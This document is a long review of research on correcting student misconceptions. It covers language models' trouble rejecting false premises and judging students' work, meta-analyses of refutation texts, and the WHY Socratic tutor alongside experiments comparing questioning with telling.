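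Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) take a similar view in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*. People in conversation keep checking their shared understanding, for instance by asking what someone means or confirming that they have understood. The paper cites a comparison of dialogues in which language models were 77.5 percent less likely than people to do this, and often proceeded as if they and the user agreed. A model that does this would accept the summer question's claim about distance even if it could state the correct distances when asked.

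According to research cited in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), people often find a claim more persuasive when a speaker takes it for granted than when the speaker asserts it. If the same is true of students, a tutor that repeats a false premise in passing may do more harm than one that asserts it.

### Finding faulty reasoning in students' work

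A tutor often sees a student's working as well as the question, which should make it easier to tell what the student believes, but models also misjudge students' working.

Imran and Bulathwela studied what they call the correct answer trap. One example from the Eedi data is (−8) − (−5). A student might subtract 5 from 8 to get 3, then make it negative because the problem contains negative numbers. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which equals 3.

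Only 343 of the Eedi responses, about 2 percent, reached a right answer by faulty reasoning, and 71 percent of these came from just two of the fifteen questions. A small model that Imran and Bulathwela trained for the task detected 57 percent of the cases in their test. Gemini 3 Flash detected 84 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the sound explanations. One version of Llama detected faulty reasoning as well as Gemini did but wrongly flagged 45 percent of the sound explanations, so the trade-off appears here too.

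Even Gemini's 6 percent false-alarm rate is a problem when nearly all right answers rest on sound reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela calculated that Gemini would then raise about 4.3 false alarms for every real case it found. They suggest that a tutor ask a follow-up question instead of announcing a misconception. For example, it could ask for (−5) − (−8), which a student who understands the method can answer in a few seconds. They also suggest that question writers choose numbers for which common mistakes give a wrong answer.

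Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested models on propositional logic, in which students apply fixed rules to statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "if". This subject suits testing unusually well because a computer can list every valid step in a proof. The researchers took 516 unfinished proofs from a university tutoring system and had seven models play students and write the next step. They then checked each step against the computer's list and classified it as the best available, valid but no shortcut to the conclusion, or wrong.

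Each model then played the tutor and judged its own steps under three conditions, seeing only the correct next step, the full explanation of that step, or the full explanation with another tutor's feedback. This made 516 × 7 × 3 = 10,836 judgments. The models nearly always recognised the best steps but had much more trouble with the others.

| Model | Valid steps called wrong | Wrong steps called valid |
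|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55% | 28% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |

The models that accepted the most valid steps also accepted the most wrong ones. Showing the models more of the solution made almost no difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The design may also have exaggerated how often models accept wrong steps, since a model that wrote a wrong step will probably accept it when judging it.

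The feedback could reinforce a student's error. In one case, the simulated student started from the premise that "G is false and B is true" does not hold, and concluded that G and B are both true. It follows only that G is true or B is false. One tutor praised the step and urged the student to build on it. Another, which was given the correct step and the first tutor's praise, called the student's step a good attempt and pointed to a different rule without explaining the error. In Yasir and colleagues' ratings of feedback, tutors scored lowest on identifying the error and giving the student a useful next step.

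Asking several models to vote may not solve this. According to *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), which covers tutoring conversations in school mathematics, models can agree strongly with each other about what is wrong with a student's thinking and still all differ from human experts in the same way. They may also diagnose a difficulty when the conversation contains no evidence of one. The experts agreed only modestly with each other, so a tutor needs to be able to say it isn't sure.

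None of these tests measures learning. Graders judge the reply to a question in CREPE and its successors, and researchers judge a diagnosis or the feedback in the Eedi and logic studies. No student takes a post-test, and the logic benchmark involves no real students.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a better diagnosis of a student's misconception leads to better teaching. In this experiment, fairly small language models tutored simulated students, also played by language models. Some tutors received the correct diagnosis, some a wrong one, and some none. Three other models judged whether the tutoring had worked. The average success rates were 74.1 percent with the correct diagnosis, 77.7 percent with a wrong one and 74.0 percent with none. Diagnosis might matter more with real students, since a simulated student may drop its error after almost any reasonable explanation.

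## Refutation texts: correcting the false belief outright

Real students give up their misconceptions less easily, and education researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s. One of the remedies they have tested most is the refutation text, a short passage that states the false belief, says it is false and gives the correct explanation.

### Replacing a false belief or refining it

The case for confronting students with their errors owes much to Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*. Their theory is one of the two that researchers mention most, out of 86 that a review counted, according to Aleknavičiūtė, Lehtinen and Södervik (2023), in *Thirty years of conceptual change research in biology*. Posner and colleagues compared students to scientists, who usually fit new findings into the ideas they have and only occasionally replace a central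 idea. They held that four conditions usually have to be met before a student makes the bigger change:

- **Dissatisfaction:** The old idea has run into problems that the student doesn't think it can solve. For the summer question, one such problem is that Sydney has winter in July.
- **Intelligibility:** The student can understand the new idea well enough to picture it, for example by imagining a tilted globe going around a lamp.
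- **Plausibility:** The new idea seems able to solve the old one's problems, and it agrees with other things the student knows, such as how low the Sun is at noon in December.
- **Fruitfulness:** The new idea leads somewhere. The Earth's tilt also explains why summer days are longer and why the Sun doesn't rise at the North Pole in midwinter.

Posner and colleagues illustrated their theory with interviews of college students who had just studied Einstein's special theory of relativity. One student accepted relativity because it correctly predicted how long particles called mesons last, which Newton's physics got wrong. But the student wrongly thought that two cameras passing each other at the same instant would take different pictures of the same two clocks, and apparently missed the mistake because they were willing to tolerate inconsistencies in a strange theory. A student can therefore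 accept a new idea and still misunderstand it. Posner and colleagues expected deep changes to be gradual, with "many false starts and mistakes", so one correction from a tutor may only begin the process.

Smith and colleagues objected to the idea that students learn by replacing misconceptions with expert ideas. They argued that if people build new knowledge from what they already know, a student whose relevant ideas were all useless would have nothing to build with. Confronting a misconception also doesn't show the student why the expert's idea is better, because the student still has to learn the standards of evidence for judging between theories. It can also make students think their efforts to make sense of the world have failed. They thought conflict between ideas was useful in class discussions, but wanted teachers to treat a wrong idea as something to refine.

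Their example is a discussion in which diSessa asked education students who had not studied physics what stops a bicycle's frame from falling to the ground. The students typically said that the spokes below the hub hold it up, as the lower books in a pile hold up the top one. They often withdrew this answer as soon as someone pointed out that those spokes are under tension and so pull the hub down. Their idea of support was sound, and they could use it to find a better answer. The belief behind the summer question also rests on a sound idea, that things get hotter closer to a fire.

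The two views suggest different first sentences for a tutor. Following Posner and colleagues, the tutor might start with a problem: "If distance caused the seasons, London and Sydney would have summer at the same time." Following Smith and colleagues, it might start with what the student has right: "You're right that things get hotter nearer a source of heat, but the Earth's distance from the Sun changes by only about 3 percent." A reply can do both, as ROMPER's corrections did by stating a resemblance before explaining the difference. Posner and colleagues themselves warned teachers against becoming the student's opponent when challenging the student's ideas.

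The better opening may depend on how firmly the student holds the belief. *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism* contrasts stable misconceptions with loosely connected ideas that come to mind only in certain contexts. When asked why summer is hotter, a student might think of standing near a fire and answer that the Earth is closer to the sun. The same student might never mention distance if asked why July days are longer than January days. As with slips, a second question can help the tutor tell whether the belief is stable.

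### What a refutation text contains

A refutation text for the summer question could read:

> Many people think that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun. This is not true. The Earth is closest to the Sun in January, when it is winter in London, and farthest away in July. The distance changes by only about 3 percent, which is too little to cause the seasons. Summer happens because the Earth's axis is tilted. In June, the northern half of the Earth leans toward the Sun, so the Sun climbs higher in London's sky. Sunlight then strikes the ground more directly and the days are longer, so the ground takes in more heat. The lean brings London only a few thousand miles closer to the Sun, which is more than 90 million miles away. In December, the northern half leans away, and London has winter while Sydney has summer.

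The sentence about a few thousand miles is meant to prevent a new error. Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues describe how children often combine what a teacher tells them with what they already believe. A student who hears that London "leans toward the Sun" could easily conclude that London gets hot because it is now closer to it.

Researchers usually compare a refutation text with an expository text, which gives the correct explanation without discussing the misconception. Here, the expository version could leave out the first two sentences and still give the true dates and distances, which would contradict the student's belief without mentioning it. It is therefore a stronger reply than answering the question as asked and saying nothing about distance.

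Many researchers explain the benefit of refutation with the Knowledge Revision Components framework, which assumes that people never fully erase what they have stored in long-term memory. When a text puts a false belief next to the correct explanation, the reader has both in mind at once and can notice the conflict. The two then compete whenever the subject comes up, and the reader has learned something if the correct one usually wins. On this account, the student in London will always remember the idea about distance and could fall back on it months later.

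### How much refutation texts help

*Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 separate comparisons from 33 studies, with 3,869 participants in total. In each comparison, one group read a refutation text and another learned the same material in some other way. The refutation groups did better by an average of g = 0.41, and only five comparisons favoured the other group.

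| Comparisons | Number | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| With an expository or scientific text | 30 | 0.36 |
| With problem solving | 3 | 0.42 |
| Tested on the same day | 17 | 0.39 |
| Tested 2 days to 1 week later | 11 | 0.38 |
| Tested 8 days to 1 month later | 13 | 0.43 |
| Tested more than 1 month later | 2 | 0.56 |
| From journal articles | 36 | 0.45 |
| From conference papers | 2 | 0.73 |
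| From dissertations and theses | 6 | 0.11 |

The benefit was no smaller in studies with later tests. But different studies used different delays, so the table does not show how the benefit changed for the same readers over time, and only two comparisons used a delay of more than a month.

The only statistically significant differences were between types of publication, and the average effect for dissertations was too small to distinguish from zero. This could be a sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect and reject those that don't. Schroeder and Kucera applied a standard correction, which estimates how many unfavourable studies are missing and adds them. This added ten studies and lowered the average effect to 0.28. Another test showed no sign of bias, and they concluded that bias was not a substantial concern.

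A larger analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024), gives some support to that conclusion. The team published its plan in advance and asked researchers for unpublished work, which made up 18 of the 71 articles. Across 10,265 participants, refutation texts beat other texts by 0.37 on tests of accurate beliefs, or 0.36 after allowing for readers' prior knowledge. The effect was smaller in unpublished work (0.31 compared with 0.39), but this difference could be due to chance. The true average is therefore probably between 0.3 and 0.4.

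Danielson and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on the topic, the style and length of the text, the readers' education, the delay before the test and many other features, but found no significant differences. The benefit did not clearly differ between comparison texts that gave only the correct view and those that presented both views without refuting either.

A badly chosen refutation might still do worse than a plain explanation. Individual results varied so much that Danielson and colleagues estimate the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26. Some groups of studies were also very small. Only four studies had people read outside a course and without a teacher or researcher present, which is probably the closest situation to a student alone with an AI tutor. The average effect in those four was either 0.24, which could be due to chance, or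 0.58, depending on the method of calculation.

In biology, Aleknavičiūtė and colleagues found that refutation texts were the most effective single method of changing students' misconceptions. But they warned that small samples and publication bias had strongly influenced the results. Many studies had also tested only whether students picked up new facts, not whether they reorganised what they believed.

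Whether refutation texts appear to help can depend on the test. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, people who read refutation texts wrote better explanations than those who read other texts, but did no better on true-or-false questions. A developer who tests an AI tutor's refutations with only true-or-false questions could therefore miss this benefit.

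It is also unclear how much explanation a correction needs. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues on false beliefs about the brain and learning. Some participants saw each belief followed only by "This statement is false". Others also read an explanation of about 56 words, with or without a picture. The bare denial reduced belief just as well, even a month later. A denial alone may be enough for someone who only has to stop believing a statement, but the student in London, who asked why summer is hot, would still have no answer.

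### Surprise and confidence

Most experiments on refutation use a single topic. Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), used six, and tested the same people again after two weeks. Their 95 undergraduates judged whether six common misconceptions were true, then read refutation texts about three of them and expository texts about the other three. Each pair of texts was almost identical, except that the expository one left out the statement and rejection of the misconception. This table shows how often the students accepted the misconceptions:

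| Text | Before reading | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository | 66% | 40% | 45% |

The expository texts also changed many minds, so a good explanation is useful even when it doesn't mention the error. Naming the error helped further, and most of that advantage remained after two weeks. But the students only judged the same statements each time, so the experiment does not show that they could use the ideas on a new problem.

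The students also rated how surprising and how confusing each text was. Those who had believed a misconception were more likely to give it up if the text surprised them, while confusion made no significant difference. Refutation texts were more surprising, which explained a small part of why they worked better (less than a fifth of the effect, judging from Mason and Geller's figures). The study also measured surprise without controlling it. A student who has understood that they were wrong will probably feel surprised and change their mind, so surprise may be a result of understanding as well as a cause of it.

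Surprise may also explain the hypercorrection effect, in which people correct confident errors more readily than hesitant ones. In *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected* (2001), Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence and then showed them the right answers. On a later test, people were more likely to correct the errors they had been sure about. They may have paid more attention to corrections they did not expect.

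This is encouraging for tutors, who might expect confident students to be the hardest to correct. A tutor could ask "How sure are you that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer?" before giving the answer, so that the student notices the conflict. But the evidence comes mainly from questions about separate facts, and the effect may not carry over to misconceptions, which are supported by a student's other beliefs. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh (2011) found that the effect lasted a week, but that people who had forgotten the correction were especially likely to repeat errors they had once been confident about. A tutor should therefore return to the point in a later lesson.

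### Muller's physics videos

In *Saying the Wrong Thing* (2008), Derek Muller and his colleagues tested refutation in videos. They randomly assigned 364 first-year physics students to one of four videos about Newton's first and second laws. The first was a short, clear lecture. The second lengthened that lecture with interesting extra material. The third added common misconceptions to the lecture and refuted them. In the fourth, an actor playing a student voiced the same misconceptions and discussed them with a tutor.

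The students took a concept test before and after watching. Those who saw either video with misconceptions improved more than those who saw the short lecture. Students who had known little physics benefited most, and hearing the wrong ideas did not harm those who already knew more. The comparison with the video containing extra material makes it unlikely that the misconception videos worked only because they were longer.

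Muller has also said that viewers tended to call the plain lectures clear and easy to follow and the dialogues confusing, although they learned more from the dialogues. He argues that students with a misconception think they already know what the lecture is about, so they pay less attention, fail to notice that it contradicts them, and come away more confident in their old idea. A tutor that explains the Earth's tilt fluently but never mentions distance could have the same effect on a student, and a high rating from that student would not reveal the problem.

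### Whether repeating a false belief strengthens it

A refutation has to mention the false belief, and researchers once worried that this could backfire. Danielson and colleagues describe three ways it might. Repeating the belief could make it more familiar, and people might later remember it but forget that it was false. Too many counterarguments could overwhelm the reader. And people might defend a belief more strongly if it is part of their identity, as some religious students do when they learn about evolution.

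Current evidence suggests that backfire effects are rare and small. Danielson and colleagues found no sign of widespread backfire. In Mason and Geller's experiment, acceptance of the refuted misconceptions rose from 21 to 29 percent over two weeks, but stayed far below the original 61 percent and below the 45 percent for expository texts. If familiarity were a serious problem, more students should have drifted back to the misconceptions. These averages could still hide a few students who became more convinced of them.

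These results are consistent with Loftus's experiments, in which people came to remember a false detail from a question. Her questions mentioned the barn as if it were real, while a refutation states that the belief is false. A tutor that repeats a student's false premise should therefore reject it in the same sentence or the next.

Mentioning a false belief is probably least risky when the student has just stated it, since the tutor's reply can hardly introduce it. The risk is greater when the tutor brings up a misconception the student has never heard of. For example, a student who asks how the Earth's tilt causes the seasons may not need to be told that many people think the cause is the Earth's changing distance from the sun.

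Asking students to defend a false belief may do more harm than repeating it. In *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 participants, corrections of misinformation had large effects but worked less well when people had come up with reasons to support the false claim. Starting with "Why would being closer to the Sun make summer hotter?" invites the student to come up with such reasons. Asking about Sydney instead points the student to evidence against the belief.

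### From prepared texts to a student's own question

Most of this evidence comes from texts that researchers wrote in advance about a misconception they knew was common. Danielson and colleagues excluded any study in which readers also discussed the subject with a teacher, another student or a tutoring program. They suggest that teachers use a refutation text to start a discussion, and do not recommend teaching science through texts alone.

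A language model can also fit the refutation to what a person has said. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This suggests that refutation by a chatbot can have a lasting effect. But the study measured how strongly people believed a theory, not what they had learned. Conspiracy theories also differ from misconceptions about fractions or the seasons, which a student may have no wish to defend.

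A tutor also has to work out which belief to refute, if any. A student who asks the summer question may know that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons and have only misread a date in a textbook, in which case they need the correct month rather than a full refutation.

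## The WHY tutor and its successors: questioning compared with telling

A tutor can question a student to find out which belief to refute. In the 1970s, Albert Stevens and Allan Collins of Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts, built a program called WHY that taught the causes of heavy rainfall by asking questions. They took its methods from human tutors, who used questions both to diagnose errors and to get students to correct them.

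### How WHY chose its questions

WHY stored the causes of rain as a chain of four steps: water evaporates, the moist air moves, the air cools, and rain falls. The program compared a student's answers with this chain and followed rules of the form "if the student does this, do that". *The Goal Structure of a Socratic Tutor* (Stevens and Collins, 1977) describes how the program presented different places, asked for predictions, offered counterexamples and set traps for students who had overlooked a necessary cause.

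Collins had worked out many more rules than WHY used. *Explicating the Tacit Knowledge in Teaching and Learning* (Collins, 1978) and *A Cognitive Theory of Interactive Teaching* (Collins and Stevens, 1981) illustrate them with lessons on farming and climate.

| What the student does | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a cause that isn't enough by itself, such as water for growing rice | Turns it into a general rule and asks if the rule is true | "Do you think any place with enough water can grow rice?" |
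| Accepts that rule | Picks a place with the cause but not the effect | "Why don't they grow rice in Ireland?" |
| Gives a cause that isn't necessary, such as flat land | Picks a place with the effect but not the cause | Japan is mountainous, but farmers there grow rice on terraces |
| Predicts wheat in Nigeria because it is warm and fertile | Asks about another outcome that fits the same facts | "Why not rice?" |
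| May believe that places farther north are always colder | Asks for a prediction that this belief gets wrong | Which has the coldest winter days, Newfoundland or Montana? |

A tutor can also follow a belief to a conclusion the student won't accept. One student thought the rain in the Amazon jungle came from water evaporating from the Amazon River. Collins and Stevens suggest asking whether most of the river's water evaporates or flows into the sea. If most of it flows into the sea, the river would soon dry up unless the rain came from somewhere else.

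*Diagnosing Students' Misconceptions in Causal Models* (Stevens, Collins and Goldin, 1978) reports that WHY could recognise a wrong answer but usually missed the reason for it. To see how people did better, the researchers had tutors teach over linked computer terminals while saying aloud what they thought the student knew and why they replied as they did. The tutors mainly tried to improve the student's understanding of the causes, starting with the most important, and to teach the student to apply it to less and less familiar places. When a student made an error, the tutors tried to diagnose and correct the misconception behind it.

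When a student's answer had several problems, the tutors dealt with errors before gaps in knowledge, early steps in the chain before later ones, and important causes before minor ones. They also made quick corrections before slow ones, and Collins and Stevens count telling the student the right answer as quick. Stevens and colleagues add that one statement may be enough to correct a simple factual error, while a faulty understanding of causes may take a long conversation.

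The summer question contains both kinds of error. The claim that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July is a factual error, which a tutor can correct in a sentence. The belief that distance causes the seasons is an error about causes, and questioning is more useful for correcting that kind.

### Sixteen misconceptions about rain

To make WHY better at diagnosis, Stevens and colleagues needed to know what people get wrong about rain. They gave eight people 32 questions, such as "What causes evaporation?", and told them to try even if they thought they didn't know the answer. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers and found 16 misconceptions behind them.

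Six of the eight people thought air cools mainly by touching something cold, such as a mountain or a cold mass of air. The cooling that produces heavy rain happens when air rises, expands and loses energy. This misconception appeared in many forms. One person said winds cool the air, and another said cold air cools the clouds so that rain falls. A tutor who corrected only the statement about wind would leave the underlying belief in place.

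The same answer can also come from different beliefs. One woman wrote that cold air hitting warm air causes condensation, which sounds like the belief about cooling by touch. But elsewhere she wrote that "Air warming up causes rainfall" and that tropical winds warm the air. She probably thought that it rained because the warm air heated the cold air. A refutation of cooling by touch would not have addressed her error.

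A few people seemed to picture air as a sponge that expands to soak up water and releases it when squeezed, and some misconceptions came from this picture. Tutors usually answered by comparing air to a container that holds more water when it is warmer.

The 16 misconceptions accounted for 58 percent of the wrong or missing answers, and 72 percent of the wrong answers alone. But the researchers drew up their list from the same answers it was meant to explain, and eight people are too few to show how common each misconception is. The study also did not test whether WHY's questions helped anyone learn.

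### The summer question in WHY's style

A tutor following these rules might turn the London student's premise into a general rule and ask, "Do you think the whole Earth gets warmer when it is closer to the Sun?" If the student says yes, the tutor asks for a prediction in a case where the rule fails, "So what season should Sydney have in July?" The student says summer, then remembers watching an Australian ski race in July and sees that something is wrong.

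The tutor now asks what else might differ between London and Sydney in July. The student suggests that London has longer days. The tutor asks for the missing step, which is why London's days are longer, and the student remembers that the Earth is tilted. The tutor then says that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July. Finally, it tests the new explanation with an imaginary case: "Suppose the Earth stayed at the same distance from the Sun all year. Would London still have a summer?"

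This student was unusually cooperative. Another might answer that Sydney is cold in July because it tilts away from the Sun and is therefore farther from it, and the tutor would have to correct that error too. The opening question is also risky because it gets the student to agree to a broader false claim than the one in the original question. A student who had to leave at that point would be worse off than one who had received a plain correction.

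### What human tutors do with errors

Few tutors teach like this. *Collaborative Dialogue Patterns in Naturalistic One-to-one Tutoring* (Graesser, Person and Magliano, 1995) analyzed recordings of 66 sessions, each about an hour long, taught by 13 tutors with little training. Three were graduate students who taught research methods to undergraduates, and ten were high-school students who taught algebra to twelve- and thirteen-year-olds. The sessions contained almost no Socratic teaching, and only 3 percent of what the tutors said dealt with the misconceptions behind students' errors.

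When a student made an error, the tutors directly acknowledged it only 24 percent of the time. They mentioned the right answer in passing 38 percent of the time, gave a hint 28 percent of the time and asked a leading question 19 percent of the time, sometimes along with other responses. In one session, a tutor pointed to a bar graph and asked what it was called. The student said "A histogram", which is a different kind of graph, and the tutor replied, "Allright, or a bar graph." The student could easily have concluded that both names were correct.

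The tutors were slightly more likely to give positive feedback (31 percent) than negative feedback (24 percent) to a wrong answer. Graesser and colleagues attribute this partly to politeness. They also point out that direct correction may discourage students and keep them from learning to find their own errors. In these sessions, students caught only 2 percent of their own errors.

Asking students whether they understood did not help the tutors much, because better students were more likely to say that they didn't. Students who went on to get an A in research methods said yes 46 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who got a B and 61 percent for those who got a C.

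Tutors also misjudge what students believe. Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong (2004) studied tutoring on how blood circulates. The tutors could judge roughly how much of the correct account a student had learned, but were poor at recognising the student's incorrect account. They overestimated how much students understood correctly and underestimated how much they had wrong. This is a serious problem for Socratic redirection, because a question that exposes one misconception may not expose another.

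Yet Graesser and colleagues cite studies in which tutored students did at least 0.4 standard deviations better than students taught in classrooms, even though most of the tutors were not highly skilled. Tutoring can evidently help without Socratic questions or much diagnosis. The studies did not compare tutors who used these methods with tutors who did not, so they don't show that either method is useless.

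### Experiments on questioning and telling

Rosé, Moore and colleagues (2001), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Socratic versus Didactic Tutoring*, compared questioning with telling among 20 university students who knew little about electricity. The students worked through lessons and simulated experiments on a computer and exchanged typed messages with a human tutor behind a partition. The researchers randomly assigned each student to Socratic or didactic tutoring. In the Socratic style, the tutor asked questions from the start and gave away as little as possible. In the didactic style, the tutor explained first and then asked questions about the explanation.

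One common error was trying to measure a voltage across a closed switch. A meter shows a voltage only between points with different electrical potential, and the two sides of a closed switch have the same potential. The Socratic tutor took seven rounds of questions to lead one student to this conclusion, first asking whether a switch is a source of electricity. The didactic tutor explained the principle and then asked another student where else to attach the meter.

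| | Socratic | Didactic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 10.4 | 14.3 |
| Average score after | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| Average gain | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| Average SAT score | 1161 | 961 |
| Average time, in minutes | 193 | 199 |

The Socratic group gained more than the didactic group, by about one standard deviation of the didactic group's gains, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. The Socratic group also happened to have much higher scores on the SAT, a university entrance test. When Rosé and colleagues controlled for SAT scores, using the 17 students whose scores they had, the advantage was no longer close to significant.

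They also note that on each of the 47 principles they tested, more Socratic than didactic students improved, which they calculate would almost never happen by chance. That calculation is misleading, because the same 20 students supplied all the results. If one group contained stronger students, it would probably do better on most of the principles. The experiment is a reason to run a larger one, but it can't show which style is better.

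Chi, Siler and colleagues, in *Learning from human tutoring*, went further and stopped tutors from explaining or giving feedback. The tutors could only prompt students to say more. The students learned about as much as those whose tutors could explain freely. Questioning therefore produced no extra learning, but it is surprising that removing the explanations did no harm. One likely reason is that the students had a text with the correct account in front of them, and they read more of it when the tutor stopped explaining.

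The timing of an explanation may matter more than whether the tutor starts by questioning or telling. *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (VanLehn, Siler and colleagues, 2003) analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring by experts. Students seldom learned a principle unless they had first reached an impasse, however the tutor explained it. Explanations sometimes helped students who had reached one. Students reach an impasse when they get stuck, notice an error, or do the right thing but express doubt about it, according to the researchers' definition quoted in LearnLab's *Learning impasse*. *What Makes a Tutorial Event Effective?*, an earlier paper on the same research, adds that too much help can prevent learning.

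A student who asks the summer question may be curious about the heat without doubting their belief about the distance. An explanation of the Earth's tilt would then come before the student reached an impasse. The question about Sydney or the sentence "The Earth is farthest from the Sun in July" could create one. The findings of VanLehn and colleagues are therefore a reason for a tutor to make the conflict clear before explaining, but not a reason to avoid explaining. Their study was also observational. The researchers did not control which principles led students to an impasse, so the impasses may not have caused the learning.

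### When dialogue beats reading

A refutation text is much cheaper to provide than a tutor, so a developer also needs to know whether a conversation teaches more than a good text. *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?* (VanLehn et al., 2007) reports seven experiments on physics problems that students answer in words. The experiments compared dialogues with texts that covered the same content, a control that earlier comparisons often lacked.

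Some students talked or typed to human tutors, some read texts, and the rest used one of two programs named after WHY, Why2-Atlas or Why2-AutoTutor, which discussed the students' written explanations with them. According to *The Architecture of Why2-Atlas*, Why2-Atlas analysed the grammar and meaning of students' sentences, while Why2-AutoTutor used a statistical method.

The results depended on whether the material suited the student. When people who had never taken college physics studied material written for those who had, dialogue did much better than reading. When the material matched the student's level, dialogue had no reliable advantage. A tutor can probably explain what a student can't follow in a difficult text, but a student who understands the text needs less of this help.

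For the summer question, this suggests that a short refutation at the right level could teach many students as much as a conversation. A thirteen-year-old would learn more from a tutor than from an explanation written for astronomy students. However, these experiments did not compare Socratic with didactic tutoring, because the dialogues mixed questions with hints and explanations.

Telling can also fail badly when it leaves the student with nothing to do. VanLehn's paper describes a study by Wood and Middleton (1975), who called it "disastrous" when three tutors taught children a construction task mostly by showing them how to put everything together and then asking them to do the same.

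### Confusion that helps

Questions that expose an error are likely to confuse the student for a while. LearnLab's *Student Uncertainty* cites research in which students who were more uncertain while using AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation, also learned more, though this correlation doesn't show that the uncertainty caused the learning.

Sidney D'Mello, Blair Lehman, Reinhard Pekrun and Arthur Graesser deliberately tried to confuse people in *Confusion Can Be Beneficial for Learning* (2014). In two experiments, people discussed scientific reasoning with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. Sometimes both characters were right about a problem, but other times one or both were wrong, and the person had to decide whose opinion was better. The characters corrected the false statements later.

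People mostly did not report being more confused after a contradiction, so D'Mello and colleagues also inferred confusion from how well people answered a question immediately afterwards. Contradictions did not affect learning among people who did not seem confused by them. When a contradiction caused confusion, people did substantially better on both the post-test and a transfer test.

This fits the idea that an impasse helps, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem because the researchers controlled who heard a contradiction, not who was confused by it. People who noticed the conflict may have been paying closer attention, and might have learned more even without the confusion. The confusion also came with a resolution, so the experiments provide little support for leaving a student confused.

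A tutor can get this effect without saying anything false. The example of a ski race in July is true, and it conflicts with the student's belief as sharply as a character's wrong opinion would. Using a true example also avoids the risk that the student will remember the tutor's false statement and forget the correction.

### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named the general problem in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007). Cognitive Tutors are programs that guide students through problems step by step and offer hints. The assistance dilemma is how to balance giving students information against withholding it. Giving information saves time and prevents floundering, but students who receive too much may not think. Withholding it makes them think, but they may get stuck or settle on a wrong answer. Koedinger and Aleven argued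 that no existing theory was precise enough to predict the best balance in a particular case.

Some simple algebra shows what the balance depends on. Let *f* be the chance that a student finds the error when the tutor asks questions. Let *a* be the chance that a student who finds it will solve a new problem a week later, *b* the chance for a student whom the tutor tells immediately, and *c* the chance for a student who fails to find it. Questioning is better on average when

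f·a + (1 − f)·c > b, or f > (b − c) / (a − c), provided that a is greater than c.

Suppose that *a* is 80 percent and *b* is 60 percent. If the tutor explains the answer to students who fail to find it, *c* might be 50 percent, lower than *b* because those students have lost time and patience. Questioning is then better than telling if more than a third of students find the error (10/30). If the tutor never explains, *c* might be only 10 percent, and questioning is better only if more than 71 percent of students find the error (50/70). These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much Socratic redirection can gain from an explanation at the end.

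Supporters of questioning also have to show that students who find an error remember the answer better than students who are told it (*a* > *b*). By the formula, if both groups remember it equally well (*a* = *b*) and students who fail to find the error do worse, questioning can never work better than telling. Rosé's results are tentative evidence that *a* is larger than *b*, but they come from 20 students.

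Questioning should therefore help most under three conditions:

- **The student has the knowledge to find the error.** A student who can compare fractions can find the error in 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, but somebody has to tell the student when the Earth is closest to the Sun.
- **The student has time.** A long series of questions may be worthwhile in an ordinary lesson but not the night before an examination, when the student has ten other topics to revise.
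- **The student ends with the right account.** Chi's students had a text, and D'Mello's characters corrected their false statements. A tutor that only asks questions needs to check the student's final explanation and supply whatever is missing.

The first condition is the hardest for a tutor to judge, given how badly human tutors diagnose misconceptions. But asking one question takes little time. If the student doesn't know what season Sydney has in July, the tutor learns that this line of questioning won't work and can explain instead.

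### Whether it is evasive to withhold a correction

Some students will object that a tutor who asks a question when it knows the answer is playing games with them. Collins and Stevens describe Socratic teaching as exceptionally motivating, but they offer no measurements to support this, and one of their examples suggests that it can also annoy people. A teacher, Richard Anderson, led a student who opposed draft resistance to agree, step by step, that the American revolutionaries should have obeyed the law. When Anderson concluded that the revolutionaries were wrong, the student replied, "No, damn it." The questioning worked, because the student then gave a better argument, that the colonists had no voice in their government, but a less confident student might have given up.

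The objection is strongest when the student doesn't know that anything is wrong. A tutor that replies to the summer question with "What season is it in Sydney?" may seem to have changed the subject. It can avoid this by first saying that it disagrees: "I don't think distance is the reason. Can you see why not, if I tell you that Sydney has winter in July?" The student then knows the belief is wrong but still has to work out why.

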